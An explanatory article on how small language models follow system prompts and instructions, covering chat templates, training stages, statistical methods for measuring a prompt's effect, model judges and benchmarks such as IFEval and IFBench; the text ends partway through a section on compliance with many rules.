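# Instruction following in small language models and the effect of system prompts

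## Small language models, system prompts and how models learn to follow instructions

A language model is a program that takes in text, predicts a likely next piece, adds it and repeats the process. The predictions depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a model's size usually means how many it has. A small language model has roughly 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, so it can run on a laptop, a phone or a single graphics card. Developers steer both small and larger models with a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation that describes how the model should behave throughout.

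The number of parameters matters in practice because each one takes up memory. Microsoft's Aion Instruct has 2.29 billion parameters at two bytes each. *「Aion-1.0-Instruct-2.3B」2.3Bのテキスト生成モデル* (2026), Local Model Watch's Japanese summary of the model's specifications, lists a file size of 4.3 gigabytes and a memory requirement of about 5.1 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary 8-gigabyte graphics card. A model with 9 billion parameters takes about 18 gigabytes at the same precision, so people with modest hardware usually run a compressed version that uses fewer bits per parameter.

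Microsoft (2025) said it built a small model into its Edge browser for privacy, independence from the network and, most importantly, lower cost, since a model on the user's own machine incurs no charge per word. Microsoft's *Phi Silica platform card*, which describes the small model that Windows has been using, also lists speed and reliability as advantages.

Current small models differ a good deal in ability. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family includes small models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, Qwen reports 82.5 for the 9B model, against 80.8 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which has about thirteen times as many parameters. The 4B model scores 79.1. Aion Instruct scores 33.4 by Microsoft's own measurement. Part of that gap probably comes from the reasoning that the Qwen3.5 models write out by default before they answer.

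Microsoft intends Aion for tasks such as summarising, rewriting and answering questions about a document the user supplies. It did not train the model to excel at world knowledge, and it warns that Aion can miss details and fail at multi-step reasoning. Such a model is useful mainly to the extent that it follows the developer's instructions for the text it is given. Aion is also about to reach many people. *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft released the weights on 19 November 2026 and made Aion the built-in model of Edge, replacing one that needed at least 5.5 gigabytes of video memory. Aion can run on machines with no graphics processor (Microsoft, 2026).

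Aion is replacing the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi Silica on Windows and is due to reach ordinary retail PCs in January 2027. Al-Joundi (2026) says in *Microsoft Aion Instruct* that most app developers don't need to do anything. The exceptions include apps that depend on specific system prompts, because the new model behaves differently. So a prompt tuned for one small model may not work as well on the next, even when the same company makes both.

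### The conversation as the model receives it

A chat application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for the developer's text, "user" for the person's text, and "assistant" for the model's replies. A short piece of code, the chat template, turns this list into the single sequence of tokens that the model takes as input. Tokens are words, pieces of words or special markers from a fixed vocabulary (Aion's has 200,029 entries).

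Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* sets out the template for one family of open models. Suppose a developer's system message is "Reply only in English" and a user then types "Bonjour". The sequence starts with a marker that opens a turn, followed by the word "system", a line break, the developer's sentence and a marker that closes the turn. The user's turn has the same markers, with the word "user" and the greeting between them. The sequence ends with an opening marker and the word "model", Gemma's label for the assistant, and the model continues from there. Once it produces a closing marker, the application stores the reply as an assistant message. When the user sends another message, the template lays out the whole conversation again, with the system prompt still at the top and the earlier reply now part of the input.

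A system prompt is therefore ordinary input. The model processes the developer's sentence with the same arithmetic as the greeting, and no part of the program checks the reply against the instruction before the user sees it. In Edge, by contrast, a developer can attach a schema to a request, for example one that requires a single number between 0 and 5, and the software is programmed to constrain the output to fit. An instruction such as "Reply only in English" works only if training has made the model likely to follow that kind of sentence in a system prompt.

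Some templates give the system prompt no marker of its own. The template for Gemma 3 and earlier has only two roles, user and model, and Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* tells developers to put system-level instructions inside the user's turn. In Google's example, the user's turn opens with "Only reply like a pirate" and continues directly to the question, so only the wording separates the developer's instruction from the user's request.

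Changing a template is easy, but it can give the false impression that the model has learned to use system messages. In *System prompts CAN be enabled with this model*, lunahr posted a rewritten template for a 2024 model whose original template refused system messages. The new template inserts the system text before the first user turn, without a role label. The software now accepts a system message, but the edit leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it cannot teach the model what text in that position means.

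The template can also be wrong without producing an error message. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a contributor investigated why a Gemma 4 model could behave differently depending on where a user downloaded it. One download source appeared to supply a short generic template instead of the proper one. If a small model ignores its system prompt, users should probably check the rendered text before assuming the model or the prompt's wording is at fault.

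### Where the prompt's authority comes from

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) discuss a common comparison between system prompts and privilege in computing, where an operating system blocks an ordinary user from doing what only an administrator may do. The comparison does not hold for the mechanism, because programmers write the operating system's check into code, whereas a language model learns precedence, the tendency to follow the system prompt when a later message contradicts it, from training. Mu and colleagues conclude that precedence can fail by accident or under deliberate manipulation. The more basic tendency to follow the system prompt when nobody contradicts it can fail in the same ways.

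Training usually runs in stages, though developers vary the order and sometimes repeat or skip one.

1. **Pretraining.** The model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This gives it language, facts and a great many patterns of what follows what, including enough to understand an instruction, but a model at this stage may well continue a question with more questions.
2. **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** Developers collect example conversations with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. When the examples consist of instructions and good answers to them, the process goes by the name of instruction tuning, and it is what makes "do this" lead to doing it.
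3. **Preference training.** The model now sees pairs of responses to the same input, one better than the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, so developers can set a reply that obeys an instruction against a plausible reply that ignores it.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** The model writes its own responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This suits instructions that a program can score, and it lets the model practise on its own mistakes.

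(Reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older and still common method, combines the last two: it fits a scoring model to people's preferences and then trains against the scores.)

Models learn what the role markers mean after pretraining. Google applies Gemma's formatter to every instruction-tuning example, and the same markers appear when people use the model. If many of those examples contain a system message and a response that respects it, the model can learn that text in this position governs what follows. If few do, or if the system messages are all similar to "You are a helpful assistant", the model has little to learn from. Small models of similar size can therefore treat system prompts differently because they were tuned on different examples.

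Outsiders mostly cannot look up which case applies to a given model. Mu and colleagues note that many models support system prompts, but few of their makers have shared details of the training data. Qwen says it scaled up Qwen3.5's reinforcement learning across very many environments with progressively harder tasks, but this description doesn't specify how much of the training involved system prompts. Developers therefore have to measure the effect of system prompts on the model they are using.

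### What developers put in system prompts

*Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) gives the best picture of what system prompts contain. It covers 407 prompts from 62 vendors, gathered from four public collections. Most are leaks or reconstructions from commercial products, and 31 come from Anthropic's published archive. A simple classifier split each prompt into paragraph-sized blocks and assigned each block one function based on its wording.

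| Function of the text | Share of classified words |
|---|---|
| Tools and protocols | 58.0% |
| Format and style | 12.4% |
| Memory and context | 7.4% |
| Safety policy | 5.4% |
| Identity and persona | 2.9% |
| Legal matters and copyright | 2.1% |
| Defence against instructions hidden in outside text | 0.2% |
| Other | 11.7% |

The "You are a..." sentence, which people tend to think of first, takes up very little of a system prompt. Most of the text is more like a manual that explains which tools exist, when to call them and what the output should look like. Among lines with words such as "NEVER" or "MUST NOT", Patsakis and colleagues counted 639 about tool use, 468 about formatting and 56 about harmful content. The share of commands that are prohibitions ranges from 29% in prompts for coding agents to 37% in prompts for narrow, embedded assistants.

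These percentages are rough, because the classifier chose the right function for only 35 of 48 blocks in a check, and a paragraph that mixes purposes is counted under just one. Errors on that scale seem unlikely to change which function has the largest share. A bigger concern for small models is that the prompts come mostly from commercial products, many of them built on large models. The average prompt for a chat assistant is 5,630 words long. Phi Silica accepts 3,500 tokens of input, and English text usually needs somewhat more than one token per word, so that prompt would not fit. It would fit in Aion's 32,000 tokens, but that doesn't mean a model of 2.3 billion parameters can follow so many instructions. The prompts for narrow assistants, which average 1,368 words, are probably a better guide to what a small model will get.

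Many prompts also contain instructions that may conflict. Patsakis and colleagues found that 286 of the 407 files contain wording that asks for both brevity and thoroughness, and 85 contain instructions both to ask clarifying questions and not to ask them. They note that this does not prove a contradiction, since each instruction may apply to a different situation. Still, when a model seems to disobey, the developer may have given it incompatible instructions.

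Mu and colleagues illustrate instructions on scope and tone with an assistant for writing sales emails, based on a real system prompt. The prompt assigns the model the role of an expert in cold emails, sets a neutral tone that is "never too excited", limits each email to one prospect, and rules out engaging with topics outside its instructions. A user then asks for a cold email to Tim Cook about cancelling an Apple TV subscription. GPT-4o, a large model from 2024, replied that it was there for sales emails and asked for details of a product. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from the same year, wrote the email. One exchange proves little about either model, but the failure is an ordinary one, because the user was not trying to trick the model and the request even included the words "cold email".

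### Checkable rules and guidelines

Instructions in a system prompt differ in how easily compliance can be checked. A checkable rule is one that a short program can verify, such as "Respond only in English", since language-detection software can check compliance in nearly every case. A guideline is a general statement of desired behaviour that takes judgement to apply, such as "respond humorously". Two readers may disagree about whether a reply was funny, and the model first has to work out what humour would mean in context, for example in answer to a question about arranging a funeral.

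Mu and colleagues, the source of both examples, make a slightly different distinction. They study "guardrails", instructions that allow an objective pass or fail, and found an average of 5.1 per prompt in the prompts they collected from two public platforms for custom assistants. The scope instruction in the sales-email prompt counts as one. A person can say fairly confidently that the Llama reply broke it, but no short program could, since it would have to recognise what counts as a sales email. Instructions like that are common, and they have some of the difficulty of a guideline because the model must decide whether the instruction applies to the case before it can comply.

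A model may keep every word limit and still misjudge which requests are off topic, so a high score on rules that a program can check is only weak evidence that the model will follow guidelines.

Patsakis and colleagues analysed texts and ran no models, and they leave open whether differences between prompts change how deployed systems behave. The practical question for anyone adding a system prompt to a small model is whether it changes the model's behaviour, by how much compared with the same model without it, and how reliably across conversations.

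## How to test whether an instruction changes behaviour

A developer who wants to know whether an instruction works can compare the model with itself. The developer runs the same inputs with the instruction and without it, and counts how often the desired behaviour appears each time. What the model does without the instruction is its default behaviour, and the prompt effect is a simple subtraction:

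prompt effect = rate of the desired behaviour with the instruction − rate without it

Many evaluations report only how often a model behaves as instructed when the instruction is present, usually as a compliance rate. This can mislead because the model may have behaved that way anyway. For example, an assistant that answers English questions in English 99% of the time would probably do so without the instruction "Respond only in English".

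Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, tested how well coding agents follow rules that oppose their default behaviour. They found the defaults by rerunning tasks with a rule withheld, and labelled rules by hand where the reruns gave no usable evidence. All twelve large models scored 3.6 to 7.4 points lower on the rules that oppose the default than on the full set. Those rules supplied about half of the verdicts in the full set, so the gap between them and the remaining rules is about twice as large. IFEval, the best-known benchmark of checkable rules, does not measure what a model does when the rule is withheld.

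Sometimes an instruction accounts for nearly all of a model's compliance with a required format. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) describes a trial in which Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from 2024, classified online comments. Almost none of its replies kept to the required True or False when it had no system prompt or worked examples, but almost all did when a system prompt demanded one of those two words.

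An instruction can also lower accuracy. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a line telling them to pick an option and reply with only its letter. Removing the line lowered the accuracy of Qwen's 7B model by 33 points, but raised that of the 0.5B and 1.5B models by 10 and 15 points. Many prompt edits have very little effect on outputs. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) describes a user study in which participants rewrote a default prompt. Their final versions changed an average of three or four out of 20 test outputs, and four participants' versions changed none.

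### Setting up the comparison

For example, a delivery company could test whether the sentence "Keep replies short and be polite" in its support assistant's system prompt changes the assistant's replies.

1. Turn the guidance into pass/fail criteria before looking at any replies. "Short" might become "at most 80 words", which a program can count. "Polite" might become "contains no insult, sarcasm or blame directed at the customer", which someone has to read the reply to decide.
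2. Collect inputs that resemble real use and give the rule a chance to fail. A customer who asks for a full explanation of customs charges makes it harder to stay under 80 words. If a rule doesn't apply to an input, leave that input out of the count, as Huang and colleagues did.
3. Run every input with the sentence and without it, and change nothing else. Removing one sentence measures the effect of that sentence, while removing the whole system prompt measures the effect of the prompt.
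4. Score both sets of replies by the same criteria and subtract.
5. Repeat with the instruction reworded, and with several replies to each input.

Runs with and without the instruction should use the same chat template, sampling settings and reasoning mode. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on mixtures of good and harmful medical advice. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked almost unaffected until 90% of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan studied training rather than prompts, but the result is a good reason to run the test with the settings that users will get.

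Most applications pick each token partly at random, to a degree set by the temperature, so the tester needs several replies per input. *evalci* (2026) notes that two evaluations of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. To measure this noise, Kaplan recommends a null test, in which the tester runs the unchanged model twice and subtracts one score from the other. The difference should be close to zero. If two runs without the instruction differ by five points, a five-point difference after adding it is weak evidence that the instruction changed behaviour.

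Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to get the same reply on every run, unless zero is the setting of interest, because this changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between questions.

### Reading the difference

Say the developer runs 200 conversations in each condition and gets these results:

| Rule | Without the instruction | With it | Prompt effect | 95% interval |
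|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 80 words | 62% | 90% | +28 points | +20 to +36 |
| Polite | 97% | 98% | +1 point | −2 to +4 |

The interval shows how far chance alone could have moved the result. A method for 95% intervals should produce a range containing the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the test. The usual formula starts from the standard error, which depends on the two rates (p₁ with the instruction and p₀ without it) and the number of conversations n in each condition:

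standard error = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n ]

For the length rule, the standard error of the difference is √(0.90 × 0.10/200 + 0.62 × 0.38/200), or about 0.04. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of plus or minus 8 percentage points. The measured difference is 28 points, so the instruction clearly shortens replies.

The politeness result shows almost nothing about the instruction's effect, even though its 98% compliance rate is the higher one. The interval includes zero, and the model was already so polite by default that the instruction could have added at most three points. To learn whether the instruction does anything, the developer needs inputs on which the model is less polite by default, such as messages from rude customers.

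The formula above treats the two sets of conversations as unrelated, which wastes information when both conditions use the same inputs. Miller recommends taking the difference between conditions for each input and computing the standard error from those differences. Suppose that, of the 200 inputs, 60 fail the length rule without the instruction and pass with it, while 4 pass without it and fail with it. The effect is still 56/200, or 28 points, but the interval narrows from about 8 points on either side to about 7. It narrows further when the same inputs tend to be hard in both conditions.

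Five replies to each of 200 inputs make 1,000 replies, but they carry less information than replies to 1,000 separate inputs would, because replies to the same input tend to pass or fail together. Averaging the replies for each input and analysing the 200 averages accounts for this. Kaplan likewise averages the results for six paraphrases of each test question and counts them as one unit. The correction can be large. On three benchmarks with groups of related questions, Miller found that the correct standard errors were between 1.1 and 3 times the naive ones, which treat the questions as independent.

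Adding inputs usually helps more than adding replies per input. In one of Miller's examples, where difficulty varies evenly across questions, a second reply to each question cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of replies can cut it by more than two-thirds. Doubling the number of questions halves it. By the same kind of calculation, a test with about 200 inputs can reliably detect an effect of about 13 points with one reply per input, or about 7 points with ten. Detecting an effect of 3 points takes many hundreds of inputs, even when the replies have very little noise. A developer with 200 test conversations therefore can't expect to detect small improvements from small edits.

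Developers should report results separately for each wording of an instruction, because an average can hide that one wording works and another fails. If they pick the best of several wordings, they should measure its effect again on new inputs, because part of its lead in the first test is probably luck.

The usual formula becomes unreliable when the test is small or the rate is close to 0% or 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated many small evaluations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. They recommend the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software provides, or a simple Bayesian one. For the 97% politeness rate, the usual formula gives an interval of 94.6% to 99.4%, and Wilson's gives 93.6% to 98.6%.

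When every conversation passes, the usual formula for a confidence interval gives a width of zero, which wrongly implies that the model can never fail. The rule of three avoids this problem. If n trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so 200 clean conversations are compatible with a failure rate of 1.5%. A model with that failure rate would get through 200 independent conversations without a failure with probability 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%. If it handled 10,000 conversations a day, it would fail in about 150 of them. Drug regulators require the same calculation for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

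### Instructions that oppose the default

The clearest way to test whether an instruction controls a model is to ask for something the model would almost never do otherwise. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) used an early form of this test in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*. They asked models to label texts with ordinary words, with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar", or with the true labels swapped. Larger models handled the unrelated words well, but even GPT-4 did about as well as guessing when the labels were swapped.

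In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) tested five sizes of Qwen3.5, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on three kinds of task with three datasets each. They paired each input with both an ordinary instruction and a changed one. The changed instruction asked for a wrong option on multiple-choice questions, the opposite label on texts with positive or negative sentiment, and twice the answer on arithmetic problems. They wrote each instruction in three wordings and had the model always choose its most likely token, so the replies did not vary by chance.

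Their main measure is a failure rate:

failure rate = P(standard answer under the changed instruction | standard answer correct)

The failure rate is the share of inputs on which the model still gives its original answer after being told to do something else, counting only inputs it answers correctly when asked normally. This restriction matters because a weak model often picks a wrong option by accident, which would look like obedience. On the remaining inputs, the prompt effect is roughly 100% minus the failure rate, since the model gave the standard answer on all of them before the instruction changed.

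The table gives the failure rate in percent, averaged over the three wordings.

| Task and dataset | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong option: RACE-Middle (reading) | 95.7 | 98.0 | 80.7 | 25.1 | 4.2 |
| Wrong option: ARC-Challenge (science) | 79.8 | 92.1 | 36.1 | 20.1 | 0.5 |
| Wrong option: OpenBookQA (science) | 70.6 | 83.6 | 30.8 | 15.7 | 1.4 |
| Opposite sentiment: social media | 95.7 | 89.8 | 29.5 | 20.0 | 2.7 |
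| Opposite sentiment: film reviews | 93.6 | 84.1 | 36.8 | 49.9 | 8.6 |
| Opposite sentiment: financial news | 97.7 | 94.1 | 32.5 | 57.3 | 2.4 |
| Double the answer: MAWPS | 60.8 | 24.2 | 25.2 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Double the answer: Calc-asdiv-a | 60.1 | 24.2 | 29.7 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Double the answer: MultiArith | 60.7 | 21.5 | 19.9 | 5.2 | 17.7 |

The two smallest models mostly carried on with the ordinary task, and lack of ability does not explain this. On the social-media texts, the 0.8B model identified the true sentiment 88% of the time and the 27B model 90%, so an ordinary accuracy test would rate them about equal. When the instruction asked for the opposite label, the 0.8B model failed on 96% of the texts it had classified correctly, and the 27B model failed on 3%.

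Size helps a lot over the whole range, but less predictably among the small models. The 2B model did worse than the 0.8B model on all three multiple-choice datasets, and the 9B model did worse than the 4B model on film reviews and financial news. The 4B model chose a wrong option fairly often for science questions but rarely for reading questions. Perhaps the model is less likely to follow the instruction when a passage separates it from the answer, though the wordings also differed.

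Some of the middling failure rates are about what random guessing would produce. A model that picked one of four options at random would have a failure rate of 25%, which is the 9B model's average on the reading questions. Guessing on sentiment would give a failure rate of 50%, and the 9B model averages 49.9% on film reviews.

The averages at 4B and 9B also don't show how much the results varied between wordings. For the 9B model on financial news, the standard deviation over the three wordings is 47 points, so the best and worst wordings must differ by more than 80 points. This model nearly always gave the opposite label with one wording and rarely did with another that meant much the same. For the 4B model on ARC-Challenge, the best and worst wordings must differ by about 50 points. Someone who tested a single wording on either model could have reached almost any conclusion. At 27B, wording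 made little difference on most of the datasets.

MultiArith is the exception to the general improvement. The 27B model solved 97% of these problems when asked normally, but gave the undoubled answer on 17.7% of them, compared with 5.2% for the 9B model. The failure rates for the smallest models here are based on very few problems, because the 0.8B and 2B models solved only about 16 and 11 of the 180. The arithmetic scores are probably too high, since any number other than the original answer counts as compliance, including a wrong attempt at doubling.

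These results may not fully carry over to system prompts. Farajidizaji and Raina tested one model family and, for reasons given in the previous section, others may well differ. Their instructions are also unusual, since few developers want wrong answers. Instruction tuning includes many examples that reward right answers, so models probably follow requests for a short reply or a certain tone more readily. On multiple choice and sentiment, Farajidizaji and Raina recorded only which allowed answer was the most likely first token, so the model could not explain its answer or refuse. They also switched off the models' written reasoning.

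Most importantly, the study put the instruction in the same message as the task, and an instruction in a system message may work better or worse. The study is strong evidence that a small model can know a task well and still not perform it differently when told to, but it doesn't give a failure rate that a developer could apply to a system prompt.

An earlier study with more varied instructions supports the same conclusion. *KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The models had to give each answer in a modified form, for example in capitals, spelled backwards or increased by one, and could reason in writing first. A program compared each reply with the single correct output, so no judge was needed.

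| Model | Correct when asked for the option's label | Average drop in points | Drop as a share of the starting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36% | 33 | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55% | 31 | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81% | 30 | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47% | 38 | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 40 | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 83% | 34 | 41.0% |

Murthy and colleagues emphasise the last column, where small models look far worse. Measured in points, the drops are similar at every size, but the smallest models started with lower scores. Qwen2.5 1.5B ended up with about 3% of outputs correct, so it could hardly have fallen further, while the 72B model still got about half right.

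Failures in KCIF are also harder to interpret than those in the Qwen3.5 study. In the Qwen3.5 study, any model that knows the right option can name another one, so a failure to do so is a failure to follow the instruction. KCIF includes spelling a phrase backwards, which is hard for a model that processes text in multi-letter tokens, so a wrong output may come from an unsuccessful attempt to follow the instruction. Murthy and colleagues used a program to sort errors into failures of knowledge and failures to follow the instruction, but about a fifth fit neither group.

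One study included instructions that should have had no effect, such as adding one to the answer if it is a number, on questions whose answer is a word. Scores still typically fell by 5 to 20%. Most rules in a system prompt don't apply to most messages, so a test needs some inputs on which the instruction should change nothing.

### When a model has to judge the replies

A program should do the scoring whenever it can, because it applies the same standard every time and costs almost nothing to run. For a criterion such as politeness, someone has to read the replies, and 200 conversations, two conditions and five wordings produce more than anyone wants to read. The usual solution is to use a language model as a judge, giving it the criterion and the reply and having it return pass or fail. The judge should use the same criterion for both conditions, and its input should not reveal which condition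 produced the reply.

Judges make mistakes, and the mistakes change the measured rates in a predictable way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of truly good replies that it passes, and specificity is the share of truly bad replies that it fails. Both come from replies that people have also labelled. The true pass rate then follows from the judge's pass rate:

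true rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity passes 48% of replies without the instruction and 72% with it, the corrected rates are 30% and 70%. The real effect is therefore 40 percentage points, compared with 24 before correction.

Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison as long as they stay the same. This is right about whether an effect exists, since the same judge will give an unchanged model the same score on average. But the formula implies that the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.6. The biases may also change. If the instruction makes replies more formal and the judge tends to mistake formality for politeness, the scores will show an improvement in politeness that isn't there. People should therefore label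 replies from both conditions so that the developer can compare the judge's error rates between them.

Overall agreement with human labels is a poor way to choose a judge. If 95% of replies are polite, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 95% of the time but can't detect any effect. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes this point and recommends looking at the gap between how often the judge accepts good answers and how often it accepts bad ones. Estimating that gap requires a labelled sample with plenty of failures. A developer can deliberately add failures to the sample, because the correction of Lee and colleagues still works when the sample and the test have different proportions of good and bad replies, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both.

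*SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models uphold norms of research integrity, provides a good example of how to check model judges against people. Three people independently labelled 1,000 responses using the judges' own criteria. GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority label in 90.8% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 91.5%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.86 for both. Agreement was lowest for covertly worded requests, both among the human labellers and between them and the judges. When people disagree about a criterion, no judge can match all of them, and the criterion may need rewriting.

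Developers of small applications can manage with fewer labels. In an example from Lee and colleagues, with the 90% and 70% judge described above and a very large test set, about 200 labelled replies are enough for a 95% interval less than 10 points wide. But a developer could also use those 200 labels to measure the pass rate directly, and on one benchmark of human preferences, none of the seven judges Lee and colleagues examined was accurate enough to improve on direct measurement. A developer with a mediocre judge may do better to skip it and label 100 replies from each condition. The interval for an effect as large as the one on length, 62% to 90%, would then be about plus or minus 11 points.

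## How well small models follow checkable rules

Researchers have tested checkable rules especially thoroughly because a program can check whether a reply follows them. Recent small models do well on short requests with up to three familiar rules. On these requests, one 8-billion-parameter model follows every rule in almost nine out of ten replies. These models do much worse when the rules are unfamiliar or there are more of them.

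Most of the tests below put the rules in the user's message, not in a system prompt.

### What an IFEval score means

Zhou and colleagues published the IFEval benchmark in 2023, and most developers of language models now report a score on it. Each of its 541 prompts combines a task with up to three rules, drawn from 25 kinds. For one prompt, the model must write a limerick about writing a limerick, without using any commas. A short program searches the reply for a comma and returns pass or fail. Other rules set a minimum number of words, ban certain words, or require a particular closing phrase or all capital letters.

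The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) lists IFEval's four scores. Two are rule-level, measuring the share of individual rules satisfied, and two are response-level, measuring the share of replies that satisfy every rule. A reply that follows two of its three rules adds two passes to the rule-level count and none to the response-level count.

Each level also has a strict and a loose version. The strict check runs on the reply exactly as the model wrote it. The loose check also tests the reply without its first or last line and without some formatting marks (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025, *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*). Suppose a model is asked for a limerick with no commas and writes one, but opens with "Sure, here's your limerick!" The greeting contains a comma, so the reply fails the strict check and passes the loose one. The strict score is more relevant to developers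 whose software reads the model's output directly, because a stray greeting would break their software too.

A published IFEval score may be any of the four, or a mixture. The InternLM2 figure, for example, is the average of all four. The benchmark also contains errors. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) corrected nearly 50 of the 541 prompts in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. In one, the written instruction was to use the letter "o" at least six times, but the checking program required fewer than six. Others included instructions to repeat a sentence containing commas and also to avoid commas. Differences of two or three points between scores from different reports therefore mean very little.

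Even a correct score covers only the rules. IFEval gives full marks to a terrible limerick as long as it has no commas.

### Unfamiliar rules

Some developers train their models on IFEval's 25 kinds of rule. Pyatkin and colleagues mention that the makers of Nemotron-4 340B, a large model from 2024, generated training examples from IFEval's list. A high score may therefore reflect training on these particular rules.

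Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new kinds of rule. They attached the rules to requests from real chatbot conversations and had people check that each rule suited its request. One rule requires a response to contain two statements for every question. Tülu 3 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. A version from one training stage earlier scored 45 on IFBench's counting rules, 35 on its formatting rules, 13 on its rules about sentences and 7 on its rules about words.

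Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's rules. That is probably part of the explanation, since training on a wider variety of rules raised Tülu's IFBench score to about 45. But many of the new rules are also harder. Keeping a fixed ratio of statements to questions takes planning and counting, which leaving out commas does not. The large 2025 models GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored below 50. A developer with an unusual rule should expect a model to follow it less reliably than its IFEval score suggests, and test that rule separately.

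### Small changes to the request

Dong and colleagues built IFEval++ to test how much a model's IFEval score changes when the requests change slightly. It adds nine variants of each of IFEval's 541 prompts, three of each of three types. The first type rephrases the request. The second adds a compatible rule but scores only the original one. For example, a prompt that asks for a blog post of at least 400 words might also ask for a blank line between paragraphs. The third changes the rule's details, such as "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", or changes the task. A model gets credit for a prompt only if it passes the original and all nine variants. They tested 46 models on it.

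The table gives their strict, response-level measurements in percent. The last column comes from a separate test in which they sent each original prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Year | IFEval | All ten versions | Same prompt, ten out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2025 | 58.0 | 22.2 | – |
| Qwen3 4B | 2025 | 85.2 | 52.5 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2024 | 73.0 | 34.8 | 53.0 |
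| Qwen3 8B | 2025 | 87.6 | 58.8 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 92.1 | 71.0 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 95.9 | 78.4 | – |

On plain IFEval, the 4B model comes within 11 points of GPT-5. The Qwen3 models reasoned in writing before answering, as they do by default, and Qwen2.5 7B did not. Small models from 2026 may well score higher, but only slightly, because IFEval scores are already close to the maximum.

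The largest relative drop from the third column to the fourth is 61.8%, for Qwen3 0.6B (from 58.0 to 22.2). Any model that sometimes fails will do worse on a test that requires ten passes, so this figure doesn't show how much more often the model fails when someone rewords a request. If Qwen3 8B passed each version with probability 0.876, independently of the others, it would pass all ten in only 27% of cases. It actually passed all ten in 58.8%, so its failures cluster in certain cases. Repeating the same prompt also produces a large drop. Qwen3 8B passed ten times out of ten on only 71% of the original prompts.

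The type of change matters too. Qwen3 8B passed the original and all three rephrasings in 79.5% of cases, compared with 72.8% for the three variants that added a rule and 69.9% for the three that changed the rule or task. Rewording alone therefore does the least harm, and adding a rule can make a model more likely to break the one it already had.

A small model can follow one word limit and fail another that is almost the same. Dong and colleagues took 48 prompts with a length rule and varied the word count from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" made Qwen3 8B fail many cases, and the model found "around" harder to follow than "at most" or "at least". Testing a single limit may therefore give a misleadingly good or bad result.

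Dong and colleagues asked two small models to rate, before answering, their confidence that they would follow a given prompt. The ratings predicted whether they did only slightly better than guessing. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, the ratings scored 0.55 for Qwen3 8B and 0.52 for Qwen2.5 7B.

They also varied the system prompt while leaving the rules in the user's message. One system prompt described the model as highly skilled at following the user's instructions, but it did not improve compliance. Three others described a user and told the model to adapt its response to that person, and they lowered the score for passing all ten versions by up to 8.2%. The description of a finance manager interested in inventory accounting clearly hurt Qwen3 8B's performance but had little or no effect on Llama 3.3 70B's. In general, the models did best with their makers'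 default, which for Qwen3 is no system prompt. A system prompt can therefore make a small model worse at following rules that the prompt never mentions, and a developer who adds a persona should retest whether the model still follows the existing rules.

### From one rule to many

Suppose a model follows each of n rules with probability p, and whether it follows one has no bearing on the others. The probability that a reply satisfies all of them is then:

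response-level compliance = pⁿ

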